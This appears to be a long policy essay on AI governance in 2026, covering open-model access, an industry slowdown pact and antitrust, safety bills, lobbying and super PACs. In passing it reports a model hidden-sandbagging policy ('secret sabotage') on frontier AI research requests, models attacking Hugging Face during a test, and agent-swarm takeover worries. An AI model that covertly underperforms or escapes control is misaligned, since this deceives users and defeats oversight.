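Restrictions may also fail quickly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and someone leaked them within about a week. Google withheld the code for a technique that copies the style of images, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. Better security could prevent some leaks, but competitors would still catch up. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, a staged release gives defenders about that long to repair their systems, which helps much more against attacks on software than against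 biological threats.

The more basic objection is that someone has to decide who gets access, and a developer that decides alone has the kind of power that open models are supposed to prevent. Konwinski says that "good intentions are not a governance system," while accepting that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful people.

Giving the decision to the government has its own dangers, as Leicht explains in *Locked Down*. The Trump administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to a powerful model through Project Glasswing, the company's program for finding and fixing security flaws, and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. Leicht says no law gave officials this authority. The companies complied partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own models alarmed them. He expects intelligence agencies to gain influence as more of the relevant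 information becomes classified, which would make it hard for outsiders to challenge a refusal.

Leicht still thinks some restrictions are inevitable, because the security risks are real. He would divide the power to set them among civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators that test models at least as well as the intelligence agencies can. He also wants research into removing a model's dangerous abilities so thoroughly that nobody can easily train them back in. If this worked, developers could publish more models, and governments and companies would have fewer decisions about access to dispute.

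Seger and colleagues describe ways to involve the public, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts before making recommendations. An assembly would be too slow to judge every new model, but it could set the criteria for access, and evaluators could apply them. Publishing the criteria would also give rejected applicants a basis for appeal.

Restrictions would matter less if they ended once comparable open models were available, since by then they would do little to stop attackers. To restrict an ability for longer, a government would have to hold back developers who were catching up, both at home and abroad. Leicht thinks it could do that by using its control of chips and the most advanced AI.

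## May rival companies agree to slow down?

The leading AI developers could agree to slow down without a law requiring it, but in the United States such an agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids separate companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can violate it even if they are sincerely trying to prevent a disaster.

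### Why a safety motive may not be a defense

Suppose four companies sell AI subscriptions for $20 a month, and each plans to release a better model every three months. They agree to release one every six months instead. Customers still pay $20 a month but wait longer for each better model. The companies spend less on training, and none loses customers to the others because all four have slowed down. For customers this is much like a price increase, since they get less for the same money.

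An agreement to slow down helps safety by ending the competition over speed, in which a careful company may lose business to a less careful rival. This safety benefit therefore requires giving up that competition.

Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A lower risk of catastrophe is a benefit to safety rather than to competition. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of unsigned answers from antitrust experts, one expert says the Supreme Court arguably ruled out weighing safety against competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding among engineers and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the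 Court rejected this defense because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

Rivals can still cooperate on safety in other ways. Another of the Chamber's experts thinks a standard-setting organization could address safety concerns under existing law, for example by writing a common test. The legal risk is greatest when companies agree on the delay itself.

A waiver would let companies agree to slow down without breaking antitrust law, but would not force any of them to. An American waiver would also give no protection in Europe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable guidance on standards set by competitors covers sustainability.

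### From the petition to the lawsuit

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 of them asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The petition raised no antitrust problem, because it asked the government to act.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) asked companies to act as well and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought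 even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging", and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. According to Constantin, Amodei thought governments needed only to permit these talks, not to take part in them.

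Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman soon added that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Hassabis had already suggested that his proposed standards body might coordinate a slowdown.

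Zuckerberg did not want to join a pact among AI companies to slow down, which Hoffman (2026) calls an "AI OPEC" in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*. This fits Zuckerberg's view that rival labs should check each other. Meta also had little to lose by staying out, since a company outside such a pact can catch up while the members wait.

On September 18 four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, in a federal court in California. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this reduced the value of customers' subscriptions. They want an injunction and triple damages. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver to show that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one to show intent. They don't claim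 that the safety concerns are fake, and wouldn't need to if the engineers' case applies. They also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove an agreement about pace. Altman's specific promise concerned evaluators, and Musk's three words didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it shows that rivals were working together in private, but they may only have been discussing how to test models. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement made their subscriptions worse. Even a weak suit could discourage cooperation, because companies have a reason not to ask for permission if asking becomes evidence of guilt. As of early December 2026,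 there were no reports of a ruling.

### What the Schiff and Banks bill would exempt

Some members of Congress wanted an antitrust exemption before the petition or Amodei's essay appeared. In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed one in an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). It covered information exchanged to coordinate delays. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year.

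Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill on July 23. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action on it. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), contains two exemptions:

- Companies and other non-federal organizations could share information or assistance relating to a covered AI security risk, in good faith and only to deal with that kind of risk.
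- They could coordinate or make agreements to reduce such risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

The covered risks include theft or distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control. They also include AI that improves itself in ways that create a substantial risk of these harms. An agreement to limit automated AI research, which is close to what Amodei wants, could therefore qualify.

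The bill puts some limits on the exemption. A company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. But companies would need only to give notice, not get approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The department would have to keep the notices from the public, and the exemption would never expire.

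The sponsors present the bill as narrower than it is. An announcement from Banks's office (2026) calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor". Schiff's press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), mentions delaying the deployment of high-risk models, but the bill also covers their development and training. A one-page summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), stresses Chinese distillation and says that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal. However, the bill's clause preserving those bans applies only to the first exemption, for sharing information. Price-fixing would probably still fail the second exemption's purpose test, but a boycott presented as a safety measure might pass.

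The case for the first exemption is fairly strong. Just Security, a legal site, argues that fear of antitrust law has kept American companies from coordinating a response to distillation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed attacks that together revealed a pattern. Companies that share such warnings can still compete on price, quality and speed. Google endorsed the whole bill, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's action fund, two groups concerned about catastrophic risk. Congress could pass the first exemption without the second.

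### The charge of forming a cartel

Sacks seems to have been the first to accuse Anthropic and its rivals of wanting a cartel. In mid-September he told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Hoffman's headline about an "AI OPEC" appeared at about the same time, so others may have had the same idea.

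Under an agreement to slow down, even executives who sincerely fear an accident would save money by training fewer models and have less reason to worry about a rival overtaking them. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of a delay was for safety and how much was for profit, and the companies themselves might not know.

Anthropic had given its critics an example in June with the policy that Konwinski criticized, though it involved no agreement with a rival. The policy came with the model Claude Fable 5. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its official report on the model. The card described measures that would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models and would "not be visible to the user." Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude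 Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was concern about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the safety measure also protected its business.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". He wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", according to Fortune (2026). He was describing the policy's effect on that argument, not necessarily endorsing it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded on June 11 that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible, though Willison would have preferred that it drop them.

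A company that limits its own product does not violate section 1, which applies only to agreements. If the three leading developers agreed to refuse this kind of help to everyone else, they would be boycotting possible competitors, but they could describe the boycott as "limiting" the "use" of AI to prevent dangerous self-improvement. The second exemption might protect it if they persuaded a court that safety was their purpose.

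### Whether the companies need an exemption

In Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao propose a structure that companies could use for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington." If companies can hold useful talks under existing law, their request for an exemption looks like a request to do more than that. Most of the Chamber's experts also oppose an exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

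These experts suggest that companies ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. This would be quicker than legislation and easier to change. It would also make companies explain a specific plan before they received any protection. But such a letter doesn't stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. And if the plan was to delay better products, the department might well refuse. Existing law probably leaves enough room for talks about testing and threats, but it leaves much less for an agreement on pace. Whether the companies need an exemption therefore depends on which they want.

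In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei is sincere. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He thinks Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, under rules that help Anthropic and that Anthropic can abandon when they hinder it.

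Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would depend on the company for access. If the evaluators earned far less than the employees beside them, many would apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, Karpf expects the money to come from people invested in Anthropic. A government could fix part of this by making access mandatory and paying for the evaluators through a levy on the industry. Amodei does call on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

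Karpf's claim that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic is less certain. A leading company loses some of its lead if it slows down while others catch up, but it gains if its closest rivals must slow down too and no other company can catch up. So the effect on Anthropic depends on which companies must slow down and for how long.

### Designs that would answer the objections

The table compares the ways in which companies might come to slow down.

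| How it happens | Antitrust risk in the United States | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One company decides alone | Low | That company |
| Rivals agree under present law | High | The rivals |
| Rivals agree under the Schiff and Banks bill | Lower, if they can prove their purpose | The rivals, after notifying the Justice Department |
| A law requires it | Low for companies that comply | Legislators or officials |

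A pace set by law would satisfy the most critics. The *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation, Karpf wants the government to have real power over the industry, and one of the Chamber's experts thinks regulation in advance is better than any exemption. Amodei has moved in this direction with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A legal limit would not resolve Sacks's fear of powerful officials, and companies might still influence it.

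Legislators would also have to decide what to measure. A minimum time between releases is easy to check, but a company could keep improving a model that it used only internally. A limit on training compute would cover internal models, but it would constrain companies less as algorithms improved.

Another safeguard is to bind only the leaders, as Amodei prefers. This makes a pact less attractive as a cartel, because outsiders can take the members' customers. It also makes the pact less useful for safety. Suppose the leaders halved their speed while developers four months behind continued at full speed. Those developers would catch up in about eight months, or somewhat later if they had been learning from the leaders' models. The limit would then have to cover them too or stop working. If it covered them, the original leaders would no longer give up anything to their challengers.

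Public records would help customers and smaller companies notice abuse, but the Schiff and Banks bill would keep notices secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a notice might describe an unrepaired weakness. The Justice Department could publish the companies' names, the restriction and how long it lasts, and withhold the technical details. Publicity alone doesn't make an agreement harmless, since the *Buist* plaintiffs say the companies made theirs in public.

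Expiry dates would keep a temporary delay from becoming permanent. Congress could let the exemption expire after three years unless it voted to renew it, and have each agreement expire after six months unless the companies showed that the danger remained. This would also address one expert's worry that technology will make a statutory exemption obsolete. Very short limits could backfire if companies all hurried on the same day to release everything they had held back.

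The easiest fix is to ban discussion of prices or customers, because the bill already does this for information sharing and Congress could extend the ban to agreements. Companies could still gain commercially from the talks, however. A company that knows no rival will release a better model before March can keep its own price high until then without discussing prices.

Companies could avoid some of the antitrust risk by tying delays to test results instead of dates. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies would not need to reveal their release schedules. An independent evaluator could tell the other companies which dangerous capability had appeared and what work to stop, without saying whose model had failed.

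## What the lobbying record shows

If safety laws protected the largest AI companies from competition, those companies should usually support them. Their lobbying is a rough test of whether the laws do protect them, because companies tend to know their own interests and spend money on politics to advance them.

### The campaign over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action sponsored it.

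Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reports that Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill. OpenAI came out against it in August 2024, saying that the federal government should handle serious AI risks. Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, also opposed the bill.

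Investors also opposed the bill. a16z ran the loudest campaign, and Garry Tan, who heads Y Combinator, was another prominent opponent. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which openly sides with the bill's supporters, also lists the investors Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi as opponents. Elon Musk, his AI company xAI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill.

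Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators dropped most enforcement that would take place before any harm occurred and let developers write their own safety plans. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. One researcher told Lovely that safety colleagues at a top AI company were annoyed with Anthropic's letter. Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's suggestions, and in late August the company gave the bill "cautious support" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

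Opponents said the bill could send startup founders to jail for paperwork mistakes and would destroy open-source AI. a16z said developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm. But the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community", although Wiener had amended the bill to exclude copies outside the developer's control. *Fortune* did not mention that a16z had invested in Li's startup.

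Lovely accuses a16z of lying. Some of its claims were certainly wrong about the bill as it stood in August, but opponents had better grounds for worrying that developers of open models would be liable for modified versions. The claim about startups was weaker, because a company that can reach the bill's $100 million threshold can afford to write a safety plan. a16z's interests also extended beyond startups, since it had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

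The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favored it 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main reason was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This was almost the opposite of a16z's fear that the bill would reach small developers. Newsom also worried about holding back innovation.

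Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone really holds Newsom's view and suspects he was repaying donors such as Conway, but it offers no direct evidence. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest developers, so SB 1047's narrow coverage can't have been his whole objection. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which he may have found easier to accept than SB 1047's liability.

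### What the opposition of large companies proves

Many opponents of California's SB 1047 had called it an attempt by big AI companies to capture their regulators. Three of the biggest then opposed the bill, which is strong evidence that they were not behind it. Even Air Street's *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, an investor's newsletter article against the bill, concedes that Big Tech did not lobby for it.

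But a company can oppose a law that would make its market less competitive. Suppose a law would cost a large company $20 million a year and drive out a small rival, whose customers would then bring the large company $5 million a year. The large company would lose $15 million a year overall, so it would fight the law even though its market share would grow.

Something like this may have happened with the GDPR. Air Street thinks Big Tech would have blocked the law if it could, because any advantage over smaller competitors was probably not worth the legal bills and fines. Yet Johnson and colleagues found that Google and Facebook gained market share when enforcement began. Lobbying is therefore better evidence of who wanted a law than of how it would affect competition.

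The companies also had different interests at stake. Meta published the weights of its models, so its opposition fits a16z's claim that SB 1047 threatened open developers. OpenAI and Google sold mostly closed models, and the capture story predicts that such companies would welcome the bill, so their opposition is better evidence against that story.

Anthropic is the hardest case. It also sold closed models, and it ended up supporting the bill, so a critic can say that it saw an advantage the others missed. But Anthropic had first asked for weaker enforcement, which would be odd if it wanted to burden its rivals. The split has continued in Massachusetts, where The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with other big technology companies over a Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every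 four months. Large developers don't all have the same interest in regulation, and a law that suits one of them may still hurt the others.

### Microsoft and a16z

Later in 2024, the heads of Microsoft and a16z (Nadella, Smith and colleagues) issued a joint statement, *AI for startups*, which said that Big Tech and Little Tech could work together on public policy. They wanted the government to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs, to count the burden on startups among those costs, and to concentrate on people who misuse AI. They also asked for protection for open-source models, access to public data, and freedom to train AI on copyrighted work.

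They argued that open models have often reduced "power imbalances" between large institutions and small newcomers. In the same statement, they said that only a company of Microsoft's size can afford its investments in AI infrastructure, and they treated this as good for startups, which can rent that infrastructure. An anti-monopoly advocate would see the same fact as the problem. They also said that regulators should not favor any one platform, but they asked for no new limits on cloud companies. Microsoft instead pointed to its own voluntary AI Access Principles.

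The concern for startups may still be sincere. But the two companies shared an interest in lighter rules, and because the statement focuses on startups, it includes little about how much Microsoft would gain from such rules.

### The push for federal preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state laws. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not.

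There is a reasonable case that a ceiling would help small companies. If 20 states each passed a different law that cost $1 million a year to follow, a company with $50 million in revenue would have to spend 40% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. The case is much weaker for the three frontier laws that states have passed. These laws are similar to one another and spare small developers most of the cost, so overriding them would mainly relieve the largest companies.

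In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked those laws without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Amodei, too, prefers one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. The companies disagree mainly about what Congress should require in return for overriding the states.

Later proposals combined preemption with some federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which one safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on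 AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. By December, however, none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report.

### Leading the Future and its rivals

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

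The network follows the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish others. Stan (2026) says in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the AI groups backed by OpenAI and a16z aimed to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Some smaller groups also joined in.

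| Group | Known backers | Aim | Some 2026 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light national rules that override state laws | Alex Bores, whom it opposed, lost in New York; Darline Graham, whom it supported, lost in South Carolina |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei | Stronger safeguards | Bores, whom it supported, lost; Gabe Evans, whom it opposed, lost in Colorado |
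| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | Mainly AI regulation | Manny Rutinel, whom it supported, beat Evans |
| Guardrails Alliance | Describes itself as workers and activists | Stronger regulation | Laurie Buckhout, whom it opposed, lost in North Carolina |

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of safety laws.

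After that, both networks grew more careful. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future spent the most on Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money behind Graham, and Stan counts $4.8 million. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

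The results are not a clear victory for safety rules. Public First also supported losing candidates. It spent $960,000 on the primary of one of them, Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama. Most Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost, so the national swing to the Democrats probably explains more of the results than AI does. Win rates also mean little. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how industry groups give small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards friends and makes the groups look powerful.

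The donors are more informative than the results. If the RAISE Act protected OpenAI from competition, then Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying to defeat someone who helped write that protection. He gave his own money and may care about things other than OpenAI's profits, but his spending is hard to reconcile with a simple account of regulatory capture.

The campaign against Bores also complicates a16z's case, because the RAISE Act spares startups from its main duties and defeating him did little for them directly. Andreessen could reply that such laws tend to expand, or that they discourage open releases, but neither explains why an organization worried about concentrated power would take so much money from the president of one of the largest AI companies.

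The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. It funds people who want stricter rules, and it may expect to gain from those rules. The record includes no well-funded group that represents small AI companies without backing from a large developer or major investor.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety advocates attacked the draft for being too weak, although one would expect it to be strict if Anthropic were using safety to burden its competitors.

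Under the draft, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a license, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic's own June plan addressed this problem by having the government assign evaluators, but the draft left that out.

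Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluator's. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

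Anthropic's draft bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. It would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this restriction went further than the FRONTIER Act did at the time. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim thinks the draft put Anthropic's business ahead of safety, though he prefers its provisions on security and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

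Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put some of the company's existing ideas into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He took the damage thresholds from California law and agreed that they might need another look. He said that courts should guard against abuse of a power as large as blocking, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever could.

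In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend its decision in court afterward, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He accepts that officials could abuse this power.

Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse after what the Trump administration did to two of its models in June. A court hearing would also address part of Sacks's complaint about needing officials' permission, and a company just above the coverage threshold could more easily afford cheap audits. The terms that angered safety advocates would have reduced some burdens that opponents of regulation complain about. They would also have helped Anthropic, so the draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit the government's power over it than that it wanted to crush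 its rivals.

Amodei has since taken a firmer position. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he set out five principles for legislation in an essay on November 30, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. A week later he answered a critic on X, in a post that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as a complete bill and that the draft's preemption clause was too broad. He promised to support mandatory tests and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and a power to block unsafe models. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum standard.

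### Capture can also weaken rules

A company that can influence legislators may prefer weak rules or none, though opponents of safety laws usually describe capture as a way for big companies to get burdensome rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

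Asked how companies exert influence, 15 of the study's 17 participants mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 managing information. The SB 1047 campaign offers possible examples of the last two. An academic with a startup funded by a16z wrote one of the most quoted articles against the bill, and legislators had to judge compliance costs partly from what companies with a stake in the bill told them. The study reports what a small sample of informed people believe about capture and doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

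The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture. One can agree and still want regulation, because the same danger exists without a new law. Companies can spend as much to block a rule as to shape one. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to examine who pays for evaluators and who writes the standards, whichever policy one prefers.

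Small companies can also shape the laws that govern them, as Stigler's small oil refiners once did. Air Street praises Mistral, a French AI company much smaller than Google, which hired a former French digital minister as an adviser and lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act for open models. Mistral argued that heavy rules would hurt small businesses and European competitiveness. Whether or not the change was wise, Mistral's lobbying shaped the law.

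Air Street offers the most useful criticism of the regulatory capture argument because it is on the same side as the people who make it. It believes SB 1047 would have centralized the industry and hurt open research, but it calls "regulatory capture" one of its allies' "loser arguments." Legislators can't follow the argument until they learn how the industry works, and those who favor regulation don't like hearing that their allies have duped them. The argument also can't explain every proposal, since large companies lobbied for some rules and against others.

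The newsletter also criticizes the slogan about regulating use instead of development, calling it partly true but noting that governments already regulate radio frequencies, engines and encryption standards directly. It advises opponents of safety laws to assume good faith, answer the best arguments for the laws, and collect figures and examples from startups. When Air Street's founders campaigned for better terms for companies founded at British universities, they gathered the experiences of hundreds of founders. A similar survey of AI startups would be better evidence of the cost of safety laws than any list of who lobbied for them.

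## How safety researchers can avoid strengthening the campaign against safety rules

Opponents of AI safety laws can use a safety researcher's warning about one kind of rule to argue against another. Suppose a researcher writes that a licensing agency could let a few officials decide who gets the best AI, then says in the next sentence that she supports disclosure. An opponent of a disclosure law could read only the first sentence to a legislative committee. But if the researcher keeps quiet to prevent this, legislators may create the agency without hearing how officials could misuse it.

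When a safety researcher says that safety rules concentrate power, her words are useful to an investor like Andreessen. Legislators expect him to say this and can discount it. They would probably take it more seriously from someone who fears AI and wants the government to regulate it.

### How often opponents borrow the warning

Documented cases of industry borrowing this argument from safety researchers are hard to find. That doesn't prove they are rare, since a lobbyist can repeat an argument in a private meeting without saying where it came from. But several prominent statements of the industry argument don't rely on safety researchers. Sacks cites Stigler. Konwinski names no safety researcher, and complains that the conversation in AI safety has been mostly about misuse when the distribution of power is just as important. Howard did use the safety camp's white paper in 2023, but he was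 arguing against it.

A dispute in November 2026 came closer. Axios reported that executives were pushing back against a view it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. The executives were criticizing a safety-minded company for opinions that Axios attributed to its staff, but those opinions weren't warnings about concentrated power. Lovely doubts that the dispute matters much, because he thinks all these companies are racing to replace people with machines, which nobody voted for.

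Opponents of regulation could plausibly borrow safety researchers' arguments about concentration of power, but this is not an established pattern, which weakens the case for researchers staying silent. Opponents already have the argument and would lose little if safety researchers stopped making it. The public might lose more, because few people work on reducing the risk of extreme power concentration through AI. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen.

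### The backfire risks that 80,000 Hours describes

80,000 Hours describes other ways such work could backfire. Publicity about how a small group could take power might give ambitious people ideas or encourage those who expect to gain. It might also start a scramble, with people trying to seize power first because they believe everyone else is trying to. A measure can also move the danger without reducing it. Closer government oversight, for example, might move it from companies to officials.

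The paper advises safety researchers to get feedback from people with good judgment, use less adversarial language, and choose work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse. It suggests "power concentration" as a calmer phrase than "power grabs". It recommends work on audits and transparency measures over detailed descriptions of how a takeover might work, since an audit is little help to someone planning a takeover.

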